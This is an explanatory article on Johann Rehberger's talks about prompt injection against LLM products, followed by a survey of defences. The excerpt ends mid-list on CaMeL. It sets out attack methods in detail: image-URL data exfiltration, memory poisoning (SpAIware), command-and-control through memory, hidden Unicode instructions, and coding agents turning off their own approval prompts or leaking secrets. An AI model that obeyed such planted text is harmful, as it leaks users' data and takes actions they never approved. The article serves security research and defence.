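# Johann Rehberger's conference talks on exploits in LLM applications

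## What are these talks, and what threat do they describe?

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who looks for weaknesses in products built around large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He reports the weaknesses to the products' makers and has demonstrated them at security conferences since 2023. Most of the demonstrations concern prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from the instructions its developer or user gave it. An attacker can do this in plain English, without writing code.

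Rehberger's background is in red teaming, which means attacking your own organisation's systems, with permission, to find vulnerabilities before an intruder does. According to his biography in *SpAIware & More* (2025), a Black Hat webinar announcement, he founded a red team in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber, and was Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts by 2025. He recalls in *37th Chaos Communication Congress* (2023) that he started his blog, Embrace The Red, in December 2018.

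His main talks on LLM applications, meaning products such as chatbots, email assistants and coding agents, are these:

- August 2023: *Prompt Injections in the Wild*, at HITCON CMT, a hacker conference in Taipei.
- 2023: *Indirect Prompt Injections in the Wild*, at Ekoparty, a security conference in Argentina.
- 29 December 2023: *New Important Instructions*, at the 37th Chaos Communication Congress (37C3) in Hamburg.
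- April 2024: an updated *New Important Instructions*, at HackSpaceCon.
- 30 October 2024: *Breaking LLM Applications*, at Microsoft's own BlueHat conference, on the programme in Microsoft's *Announcing the BlueHat 2024 Sessions* (2024).
- December 2024: *SpAIware & More*, at Black Hat Europe in London, where Black Hat (2024) scheduled the briefings for 11 and 12 December.
- December 2025: *Agentic ProbLLMs*, at the 39th Congress (39C3). Rehberger had given earlier versions at five events since August, according to his own record of the research (2026).
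- 4 March 2026: *Your Agent Works for Me Now*, at [un]prompted, a conference for people who work on AI security.
- 23 June 2026: a keynote based on *Agentic ProbLLMs*, on the conference programme of Stanford (2026).

Over these three years, the targets changed from chatbots with a few plugins to agents that write code and operate a computer, but the underlying weakness stayed the same. The 37C3 talk explains that weakness, starting with the basics.

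### Why a chatbot keeps obeying planted text

A language model keeps no memory between requests. Rehberger, who had worked on Microsoft's SQL Server, contrasted it on stage with a database, explaining that each query to the model is a separate transaction that leaves nothing stored. He called the chatbot's apparent memory an illusion, according to the transcript from the Chaos Computer Club (2024), the German hackers' association that runs the Congress. The software around the model stores the conversation and resends all of it with each new message.

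The slides for the Taipei talk give a short example. The user says hello, and the model receives one message. When the user then asks the chatbot's name, the model receives three: the greeting, its own reply and the question. Each further turn adds two messages, so at turn *n* the model receives 2*n* − 1 messages, all but one of which it has processed before. The context window is all the text a model receives for one reply. It also includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and any documents or web pages that the application has fetched. Its size is limited, so in a long conversation the oldest material eventually falls out.

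This arrangement keeps an injection alive. Suppose a chatbot reads a booby-trapped web page at turn three. The page's text joins the stored conversation, so the model reads it again at turn four, at turn five and at every turn after that, although the user visited the page only once. The outline of *New Important Instructions* calls this persistence, and it lasts for as long as the attacker's data stays in the context window. A fresh conversation ends it. (Rehberger later got round that limit through ChatGPT's long-term memory, in the attack he named SpAIware.)

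The model may obey the page because of how developers typically build a prompt: they write an instruction and paste the material to be processed underneath. The developer's words and a stranger's are then in the same string, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material. In Rehberger's smallest example, ChatGPT was asked to summarize a text that consisted of an order to forget the summary and print ten emoji, and it printed the emoji.

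Rehberger illustrates the threat with a restaurant ordering bot from a prompt-writing course by OpenAI and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The system prompt contains the menu and prices, and the bot chats with the customer and totals the bill. Normally, the bot charges $2 for a Diet Coke. In Rehberger's version, the customer writes under the heading "IMPORTANT" that the drink is on sale for $0, and the bot charges nothing.

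At the end of the course exercise, the bot wrote out the order as a structured record for other software to process, and the record included the false price. Rehberger left open whether a real restaurant's ordering system would look up the price itself, which would defeat the trick, or use the model's figure without checking it and give the customer a free drink. He compared this to web development in the 1990s, when sites relied on the visitor's browser for security checks.

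### When a third party plants the text

In the restaurant example, the user is the one cheating. Rehberger's talks are mostly about indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim of a third party who places the text in a web page, email or document that the model later reads for the user.

Rehberger's introductory case is an AI writing feature that Google added to Google Docs in 2023, which summarises or rephrases text the user selects. He hid instructions in a document, and instead of a summary the feature produced a warning that it had detected malware, with a phone number to call for help (he used the number of Google's headquarters). A real scammer would first have to get the text in front of a victim, but that is not hard. Tom's Hardware's *Google Docs AI Open to Prompt Injection Attacks* points out that someone working on a long document with passages copied from elsewhere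 might easily miss a planted line, which could be in the middle of a paragraph or in white text on a white background.

Rehberger reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Google closed the report as intended behaviour that it would not fix. He recounts this in Embrace The Red's *Google Docs AI Features* and concedes that the impact was probably limited at that point. The feature could only write text, so the attack still needed a person to believe the message and pick up the phone. The case matters more for its effect on trust, because the warning appears inside Google's product, where the user expects Google's answer, and nothing marks it as a stranger's work.

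At 37C3, Rehberger compared indirect injection to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. The comparison is loose when the model can only produce text, but becomes much closer when the application gives it tools to do things such as browse, send email or run code.

Pictures can also contain instructions. The 37C3 talk opened with a photograph of a panda that ChatGPT identified as a monkey. Rehberger was alluding to Ian Goodfellow's work of about ten years earlier, in which small, calculated changes to an image's pixels made a classifier mislabel it. At the end of the talk, Rehberger revealed that he had instead used writing in the picture to tell ChatGPT that the animal was a monkey.

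Rehberger sorts the wording of injections into four groups. Some tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Others accept those instructions and add another task. A third, large group confuses the model, for instance by switching languages or encoding the text. The last group uses automated search to find strings that work.

### Two ways of sorting the threats

The 37C3 talk divides the dangers of LLM applications by who causes the harm.

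| Who causes the harm | Rehberger's heading | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Misalignment | Bias, offensive output, invented facts, hidden backdoors |
| The user | Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection | Breaking the model's rules, reading or overwriting the system prompt |
| A third party | Indirect prompt injection | Scams, data theft, misuse of plugins |

Rehberger uses "misalignment" for nearly anything that goes wrong without an attacker in the conversation. The term is usually narrower in AI safety research, where it means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Rehberger's three headings also appear, in the same order, in the agenda of *Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, 2023), a talk at Black Hat USA.

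Sorting by culprit is useful because it shows whom a defence has to stop. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests targets the misbehaving user. It does little for an honest user whose assistant opens a hostile email, since the email may request something ordinary, such as forwarding a message. The categories are not always distinct, since a backdoor counts as a fault of the model, but Rehberger's account of it involves tampered training data and so possibly an outside attacker. They also don't indicate how severe the damage is, because indirect injection can lead to a rude poem or a stolen password.

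By Black Hat Europe a year later, Rehberger was grouping his findings by what the attack damages. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a paper from the same month that draws on the talk, uses the CIA triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that information security traditionally protects.

Confidentiality means that private information stays private. In the paper's simplest example of a failure, a developer puts secrets in the system prompt, assuming users cannot see it. The user's messages enter the same prompt, and a user can often get the model to repeat the rest. In more serious cases, a user's data reaches an outsider, most commonly through the web address of an image that the chatbot displays.

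Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the information. The paper again cites the false malware warning in Google Docs, which it lists as still unresolved about eighteen months after it was reported. The attacker left the document intact but misled the user about it.

Availability means that a system works when someone needs it, and Rehberger notes that discussions of prompt injection rarely cover it. One of his examples uses ChatGPT's long-term memory, a store of facts about the user that the application adds to later conversations. ChatGPT could save new memories without the user's approval, so an injected instruction could save a false memory telling it to refuse all further answers. The refusals would carry over into new conversations. Rehberger also tried to trap ChatGPT in a loop, using a tool whose output included an instruction to call the same tool again. OpenAI had anticipated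 this and stopped the loop after ten calls.

The triad is familiar to organisations, which already write their security policies around it, and one of the paper's stated aims is to narrow the gap between industry security work and academic research on machine learning. It also brings out harms that a list of data leaks would miss, especially an assistant that refuses to respond. But it doesn't distinguish between attackers. A user coaxing out a system prompt and a stranger stealing that user's email both count as losses of confidentiality, though the remedies have little in common. A single attack can also fit more than one category. In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, a web page made ChatGPT switch a user's private code repositories to public. The paper classes this as a loss of confidentiality, although the attacker caused it by changing settings, which is a matter of integrity. Neither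 scheme measures how often such attacks happen, because the examples are researchers' demonstrations and not a count of real victims.

### Where the idea came from, and why the SQL comparison fails

Others discovered prompt injection before Rehberger, and *Trust No AI* credits them. The security company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published its account that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report. Riley Goodside had publicly demonstrated the problem before Preamble published its account. Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate text that contained an instruction to abandon the translation, and GPT-3 followed that instruction.

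A day after Goodside's post, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He has since stressed, in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), that he coined the term but did not discover the flaw. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave the indirect form its first detailed treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. They classified the possible attacks and tried them on Bing Chat and their own test applications. Rehberger, who had been calling the same thing "AI injection" before he knew the literature, recommended the paper to his Hamburg audience.

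Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and the name has shaped how security people think about the problem and partly misled them. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database delete its records. Prompt injection starts from the same mistake of combining trusted and untrusted text in one string.

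A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command with a placeholder for the username and supplying the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped that language models might get a similar separation, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such inputs, and that injections placed in the data still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then designed.

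Rehberger makes the same distinction. He said at 37C3 that SQL injection and prompt injection are very similar from the attacker's side, but that he knows how to prevent SQL injection every time and can't guarantee the same for prompt injection. They differ because a database engine separates commands from values before it acts on either, while a language model turns everything in its context window into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Labels can mark a passage as data, and training can make the model more likely to respect them, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and training can't guarantee that the model will respect them.

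Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up the argument in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve it. According to the agency, there is no distinction between "data" and "instructions" inside the model, which only predicts the next token. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the concern that organisations that treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection leave their systems open to attack.

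## What exploits did the 2023 and 2024 talks demonstrate?

In most of the demonstrations at 37C3, a chatbot read a page or document that Rehberger had prepared and then sent him some of the user's data. The slides and the recording establish what he showed. The abstract is weaker evidence because he wrote it in advance and labelled it a draft that might "change quite a bit" by the end of December. Most of the dates and the details of the fixes come from his later write-ups.

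### Leaks through images

Chatbots commonly format their replies in Markdown, a simple notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and pictures. The application turns the Markdown into a web page. If the reply includes a picture, the user's browser automatically fetches it from whatever address the model wrote. That address can include extra text at the end, which the server receiving the request can record.

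An attacker can combine ordinary features of an LLM application to get data out. The attacker injects instructions for the model to display a picture from the attacker's server and to put part of the conversation in the picture's address. When the browser requests the picture, the attacker can read that data in the server's log, even if there is no picture at that address.

Rehberger built this attack for Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, in April 2023. According to the transcript from the Chaos Computer Club, he instructed the chatbot to wait two turns before leaking anything, which showed how closely an attacker could direct it. Bing Chat had the whole web page in its context window, so someone who controlled only a comment on the page could read the rest. Rehberger's test page contained a password, and his server received it along with a summary of the page.

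Microsoft fixed this in May 2023 with a Content Security Policy, a rule that tells the browser which sites a page may load material from. After that, Bing Chat could load images only from a few domains that Microsoft owned.

An audience member asked whether the user would notice such a leak. Rehberger answered that it depends on the application. ChatGPT usually displayed the address piece by piece, so an attentive user might catch it, while some other chatbots displayed the whole reply at once.

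### Why Google's rule was not enough

Google already had a rule of this kind when Rehberger tested Bard, its chatbot at the time, in September 2023. He developed the attack with the researchers Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake. Bard had just gained extensions that let it read a user's email and documents. Google Docs let people share a document without the recipient's consent, so an attacker could place a hostile document where Bard might find it.

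The injection worked, but the browser refused to load the image from Rehberger's server. He explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* how he got past the rule that blocked it. The rule allowed images from anywhere on certain large Google domains, and Google's Apps Script service lets customers run their own small programs at addresses on those domains. Rehberger wrote one that copied incoming data into a Google document of his own. In the demonstration, a user told Bard that he lived in Seattle and then asked about the hostile document, and the opening words of the conversation appeared in the attacker's document.

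A list of permitted sites therefore stops leaks only if the attacker cannot receive data at any site on it. Google's ownership of the domains did not guarantee this, because Google let outside users run programs on them.

Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September. A month later, he asked whether he could present it at Ekoparty, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Google had left the image rule unchanged and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that Google was now filtering data out of the image addresses.

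### ChatGPT and the November 2023 table

One of the 37C3 slides lists the status of seven products as of November 2023. Rehberger marked six as fixed: Bing Chat, Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the chat service Discord, Bard, and the developer platforms Azure AI from Microsoft and Vertex AI from Google. He wrote "won't fix" beside ChatGPT, whose leak he had reported to OpenAI in early April.

By then, two of ChatGPT's newer features had made the leak more serious. Code Interpreter let users upload files for analysis, and an injection could make ChatGPT read those files and send out their contents. Custom GPTs let anyone publish a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. Rehberger made one that played tic-tac-toe and prompted the player for an email address and password. He had turned off browsing and every other tool, so it appeared unable to send data elsewhere, but it could still display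 images. During the game, ChatGPT displayed a message that it was not allowed to ask for passwords, but it still sent the data.

The table was out of date when Rehberger showed it on 29 December. He told the audience that OpenAI was the only company that had not considered the leak worth fixing, but later added that it had begun making improvements about ten days earlier. Willison (2023) linked to Rehberger's account of the change on 21 December, which fits that date. OpenAI's position in November was "Won't fix", as the draft abstract also reports. In his April 2024 slides, Rehberger kept the old table and described the new protection separately.

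That protection, url_safe, made the ChatGPT web page check the address of any image in a reply with OpenAI's server and display the image only if the server classified the address as safe. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger welcomed the change but found that small amounts of data could still leak. OpenAI did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. The check existed only in the web version, and ChatGPT's iPhone app still loaded images without it.

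### Stealing email and exposing code

An image can leak only what is already in the conversation. In 2023, OpenAI offered plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services, and an attacker could use them to bring more data into the conversation or change the user's accounts.

Rehberger first noticed the danger when a web page made ChatGPT search for flights through a travel plugin, although the user hadn't asked it to. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. In this case, ChatGPT used the user's permissions to follow an instruction from the web page.

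In May 2023 he used the same weakness to steal email. The victim had one plugin for reading web pages and another from Zapier, a company that connects online services, with access to the victim's inbox. The attack went as follows, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

- The user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, and the page contained the attacker's instructions.
- ChatGPT used the Zapier plugin to fetch the latest email and summarised it.
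- It added the summary to a web address belonging to the attacker, and opened that address with the browsing plugin.

The email in the 37C3 recording was about a password reset. Willison called the attack the first working example he had seen of a prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Rehberger said on stage that Zapier fixed its plugin within 24 hours by requiring a logged-in user to confirm the action. Without the login requirement, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself. OpenAI also changed its plugin store's policy to require this kind of confirmation.

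The Chat with Code plugin did not follow the policy. It gave ChatGPT access to a user's account on GitHub, where programmers store their projects, and a hostile web page could make ChatGPT list the user's private projects and make them all public. In the demonstration, Rehberger only opened the page. ChatGPT had sometimes asked him to confirm, so he had added a line telling it not to ask. That worked because the software did not require confirmation.

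Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act on their account at another. He tested a few and found more with the same weakness, but he did not show that all 51 were vulnerable. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he complains that OpenAI did not seem to enforce its policy and that he had contacted the company at least four times with little response.

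OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an entry on GitHub unprompted while the plugin was switched on. Apparently no attacker was involved. Rehberger writes in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, on Embrace The Red, that the removal came a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. OpenAI later dropped plugins altogether. In their replacement, a developer can mark an action as consequential so that ChatGPT must ask the user first.

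### Planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory

In all these cases, the user could remove the injection by starting a new conversation. ChatGPT's long-term memory made it possible for an injection to persist across conversations. OpenAI introduced the feature in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

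ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, much as it does to search the web. Because this needed no approval from the user, an attacker could use a web page, document or image to make ChatGPT store whatever they wanted. Rehberger reported this in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue rather than a security problem.

In June he sent OpenAI a more damaging version, SpAIware. The false memory was an instruction to add every user message and reply to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The image could be invisible. A user who had opened the malicious page once would leak every later conversation as well.

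On the web, the url_safe check hindered this attack. Each version of ChatGPT had to request the check from OpenAI's server before displaying an image, and the new macOS app did not. Rehberger had warned of this gap in December 2023 and suggested enforcing the check on the server, where one change would protect all users. OpenAI still released its macOS and Android apps in 2024 with the same gap.

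OpenAI fixed the macOS app in version 1.2024.247 in September 2024, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference in Canada on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from sending the data out, but a web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory, as he stresses in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

### Sending ChatGPT new orders

At Black Hat Europe in December 2024, Rehberger demonstrated remote control through the same opening, according to both Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* and Rehberger's *Trust No AI*.

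The attack began when ChatGPT read a GitHub page that contained injected text. The text made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory to visit another page at the start of each new conversation and follow the commands there. The attacker could then change the commands by publishing a new page, without reaching the victim again. This is a command and control (C2) channel, which criminals also use to direct networks of hijacked computers.

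ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had visited, so it might receive old instructions if it returned to the same address. To avoid this, Rehberger had it keep a count in its memory and visit a new page each time. His first instructions changed ChatGPT's memories to describe the user as a 102-year-old named Neo who lived in the Matrix. Another instruction told it to draw a picture based on those memories, and the picture matched them.

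To send data back, Rehberger needed to bypass url_safe, which by then also protected the macOS and iPhone apps. He found that url_safe accepted some sites where an attacker could open an account and read incoming requests. Google's rule for Bard had much the same flaw. He reported the url_safe problem to OpenAI in early October 2024.

He described the result as the foundation of a new kind of botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator. The comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's power, because the attacker controlled the chatbot and its tools, not the user's computer, and ChatGPT fetched new instructions only when the user talked to it. In the slides for his talk, published by Black Hat (2023), Greshake had already raised the possibility of infecting a model's memory and having the model fetch instructions from a server, and had included the question "LLM Botnets?" Rehberger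 showed that both techniques worked in a widely used product.

### How OpenAI repaired url_safe

The repair took most of a year. The security company Tenable independently found a similar weakness and reported it on 10 December 2024. It had asked OpenAI for updates six times by early March 2025, and the problem was still unresolved when it published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025).

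On 1 August 2025 (the date given in Willison's *The Summer of Johann*), Rehberger announced that some of the weaknesses he had reported in October could still be exploited. They had also become more serious because ChatGPT now put a record of recent conversations in its context window. He showed in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that an attacker could therefore steal past chats as well as future ones.

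OpenAI tightened the check around that time, which stopped the attacks from Black Hat. It described the new method in a paper that Rehberger discusses in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. ChatGPT may now open an address if OpenAI's web crawler has already come across it or if the user typed it into the chat. An address that the model has just composed from someone's private data should fail both tests. This rule is better than a list of trusted sites because it applies to the whole address, which has to contain the stolen data.

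Rehberger called it a significant improvement, though he thinks an attacker could still extract small amounts of information. OpenAI says its safeguards are meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but don't guarantee that the pages the agent opens are free of harmful instructions.

### Invisible text and chosen readers

The Microsoft 365 Copilot attack extracted data through a link the user had to click. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, with access to a user's email and documents. Rehberger describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. The London talk probably covered it too, since the abstract for the May 2025 webinar version, in *SpAIware & More* (Rehberger, 2025), lists Copilot, hidden text and conditional instructions among its subjects.

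The attacker sends an email containing injected text. When the user asks Copilot about the email, the injected text makes Copilot search the inbox for something valuable without asking first. In the demonstrations, Copilot found sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service. Microsoft had closed the image route in 2023, so Copilot instead wrote a link with the stolen text hidden in its address.

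The exploit hid the text using a little-used set of characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer. The set duplicates the ordinary alphabet, and language models can read and write it, but most software doesn't display it. The user therefore saw a harmless-looking link, and clicking it sent the hidden text to the attacker. The user could stop the attack by not clicking, but it was hard to judge the link without seeing what it contained.

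Microsoft was slow to treat this as serious. Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he submitted the complete attack. He planned to present it at HackSpaceCon in April but withheld it when Microsoft asked for more time. By 2 July his test no longer worked, and *Trust No AI* dates the fix to that month. Copilot had stopped displaying the links, but Microsoft did not answer when he asked what else had changed.

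Attackers could also target specific Copilot users. Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager, so injected text can include instructions that apply only when those details match a target. The same email might produce an ordinary summary for most employees and a scam for the chief executive. Such an attack would be hard to investigate, because a colleague or security analyst who opened the email with their own Copilot might see nothing wrong.

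### What Black Hat Europe added

The attacks at 37C3 ended with the conversation, and the attacker had to decide on the instructions beforehand. By Black Hat Europe, one hostile page could affect every later conversation, and the attacker could keep changing the instructions. Fixes also became harder to judge, because blocking an image stops the data from leaving but doesn't remove the planted memory, which the attacker may be able to use again if another way to send data out appears.

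Other researchers found the same combination in ChatGPT a year later. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, some of which could expose a user's memories and chat history. Microsoft 365 Copilot later gained a memory too. Rehberger planted instructions there that leaked data, as he recounts in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* on Embrace The Red. Microsoft has since patched those flaws.

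## What defences do the talks recommend, and have they held up?

In his 37C3 talk, Rehberger listed some defences against prompt injection, but warned that "there is no discrete deterministic solution" and "there might never be one". A deterministic solution would work every time, as placeholders do against SQL injection. The measures he listed only reduce the risk. He added more measures a year later in *Trust No AI*.

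The talks recommend measures for both prevention (keeping an attacker from fooling the model) and containment (limiting what a fooled model can do).

| Measure | Where Rehberger recommends it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and moderate content | 37C3 | Prevention |
| Have a second model give a yes-or-no verdict | 37C3 | Prevention |
| Limit the length of requests, untrusted text and replies | 37C3 | Some of both |
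| Give the application as few permissions as possible (least privilege) | 37C3 | Containment |
| Restrict where images may load from | 37C3 and the paper | Containment |
| Distrust everything the model writes | 37C3 and the paper | Containment |
| Require approval before sensitive actions | The paper | Containment |
| Encode output for the place that displays it | The paper | Containment |
| Limit loops, run time and the rate of requests | The paper | Containment |

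Encoding matters because a model's reply can contain characters that other software treats as commands. A web browser may run part of the reply as code, and a text terminal may execute invisible control codes in it. Encoding turns these characters into harmless visible text. The dangerous characters differ between browsers and terminals, so the developer has to know where the reply will appear. Rehberger cites DeepSeek's chatbot, where a failure to encode replies let an attacker take over a user's account.

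He also wants approval requests to show the user what the application is about to do and which data it will use. He counts fetching private data as a sensitive action, because an attacker may use it as the first step of a leak.

### Why Rehberger relies on containment

Nearly all the measures in the 2024 paper are meant to contain an attack, because prevention depends on a model or filter recognising hostile text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through. A browser rule that blocks images from unknown servers, for example, works however the text is worded.

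Later tests support this choice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of their developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and revised them repeatedly, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

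Several types of prevention failed. Two defences that emphasise the user's instructions in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but let through over 95% of the adapted ones. A model that its developers had trained to resist injections let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Three of four filters failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every one of a selection of the test cases. An automated search broke 69% of the same selection.

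These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, could see the filter's confidence level. Many real attackers have neither advantage, so the figures don't predict how often a filter would fail in everyday use. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attacks.

Prevention may also work for one model and not another. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), a defence that halved successful attacks on Claude Haiku could make no difference on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

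### What went wrong in coding agents

Containment can also fail if its limits have gaps. At 39C3 in December 2025, Rehberger presented flaws in coding agents, which read a programmer's files, write code and run commands. He described an "AI kill chain" in which an injection reaches the model, the model misuses the user's permissions, and the software runs a tool automatically. Asking the user for approval before a tool runs should break the chain at the last step.

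Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands, but it had a list of supposedly safe commands that it ran without asking. Some of these looked up internet addresses. An injection could make Claude Code put a secret, such as an access key, into the address it looked up, and the lookup would send the secret to the attacker's server. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* recounts that Rehberger reported this on 26 May 2025 and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

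Claude refused some of Rehberger's attempts. For example, it would not send data to domains known for security testing, but it complied when he used an ordinary domain of his own. He suggested that Anthropic take the risky commands off the list of those that run without the programmer's approval, so that the safeguard would not depend on the model detecting an attack.

Claude Code later had a similar problem with another list. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, it could open any page on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face without asking, including pages that an attacker had put there. Google's image rule for Bard had the same gap.

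GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, had a more basic flaw. It could write to files in a programmer's project without approval, including the one that held its own settings. An injection could make Copilot turn off all approval requests and then run the attacker's commands on the programmer's computer. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it that August as CVE-2025-53773. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, he argues that a person should ideally approve any file change before the agent makes it. He found similar flaws in the agents Amp and AWS Kiro.

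In a November 2025 post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, a researcher reported bypassing the Copilot fix and said Microsoft had released another. Settings files also created a risk in Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a hostile project's settings could make the tool run an attacker's commands when a user opened the project.

The third problem had still not been fixed at the time of the talk. Google's Gemini models read the invisible Unicode characters used in the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack and treat them as instructions. Rehberger showed a GitHub request that seemed to ask only for a small code change and better comments, but also contained hidden instructions that Google's coding agent Jules followed. Google first received a report about the characters in February 2024 but had not blocked them in the model or its API, so applications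 built on Gemini had the same problem.

OpenAI filters the characters at that interface, according to heise online's report on the talk, *39C3*. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) records that Google had declined to patch the flaw two months before the talk. Unusually, prevention could be deterministic here, because a program can delete a fixed set of characters from every input. An attacker could still write the same instructions in visible text.

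Rehberger combined flaws in four coding agents to make AgentHopper, a proof-of-concept virus. An injection in one project made the programmer's agent run a program that copied the injection into other projects and uploaded them to GitHub, where the next programmer's agent could pick up the injection. The program needed Rehberger's approval before infecting each project. The vendors had patched all four flaws by the time he described the virus in Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*.

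### Assume breach

In 2023 Rehberger told developers not to trust the model's output. By 39C3 he advised them to "assume breach", meaning to plan as if an attacker already controlled the agent. He compared agents to potentially malicious insiders. He attributed the flaws to developers who let the model decide what to trust, isolated its tools poorly and gave users too little control.

His advice to companies, as heise online reports it, was to:

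- turn off any mode in which the agent approves its own actions
- run agents in isolated containers, or preferably in the cloud, where they are further from the programmer's own machine
- keep secrets that open other systems off programmers' machines
- review the security of their agents regularly.

He also said that all security controls must come after the model's output, so that other software decides whether to allow the actions the model proposes. Against the AgentHopper virus, he recommended password-protecting the keys that programmers use to upload code, and having GitHub restrict changes to a project's important branches. Either could stop the virus from spreading even if it had taken over the agent.

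When an audience member asked about the vendors' fixes, Rehberger said that slightly rewording an injection would not get around them. That is plausible for a fix such as removing a command from a list, because the injection's wording then no longer matters. But an attacker might still reach the same result another way, as the second Copilot fix suggests.

Even when the agent can't turn off approval requests, people who see them constantly may start to click "yes" without reading. This is a reason to isolate the agent as well, so that a careless click does less damage.

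### What the March 2026 talk added

At [un]prompted in March 2026, Rehberger returned to command and control, this time with agents that work in the background, including OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can read email and use a computer. His server, Agent Commander, sends hijacked agents new orders in plain language, and the agents decide how to carry them out. In Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, he describes hijacking an OpenClaw agent with a single email that the user did not need to open. The injection in the email added instructions to a routine that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default.

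Some agents followed only part of their orders, and one noticed the planted instructions later, while summarising its notes for the day. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks than other models, but Rehberger could still find reliable ways past it.

He also got around a containment measure in Gemini. Google had turned off Gemini's access to the user's email and documents while it processed untrusted text. Rehberger's injection took effect at the user's next message, when access was restored. According to a summary of the transcript on the website AI Era, he still considered Google's control a step in the right direction. He advised developers to assume that an injection can trigger any tool unless a control prevents it, and to block risky combinations of tools.

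Isolation can also fail, because an agent in a container may read a hostile email and pass the injection on in a summary to a second agent with more permissions. To detect and stop attacks, Rehberger therefore also advised keeping records of prompts, watching settings files for unexpected changes, and being ready to shut agents down and replace their passwords. In the talk's abstract, he complained that new products keep reintroducing known weaknesses even when simple fixes exist.

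Later in 2026, Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had recently made the default and was relying on to protect users from prompt injection (Willison, 2026).

### Is there really no deterministic solution?

Two designs from 2025 come closest to challenging Rehberger's claim. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, and a group at Microsoft built FIDES. Both use ordinary software to enforce rules on what an agent may do.

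CaMeL builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, which was to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, includes a description of how CaMeL works:

- A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It does not see the untrusted text.
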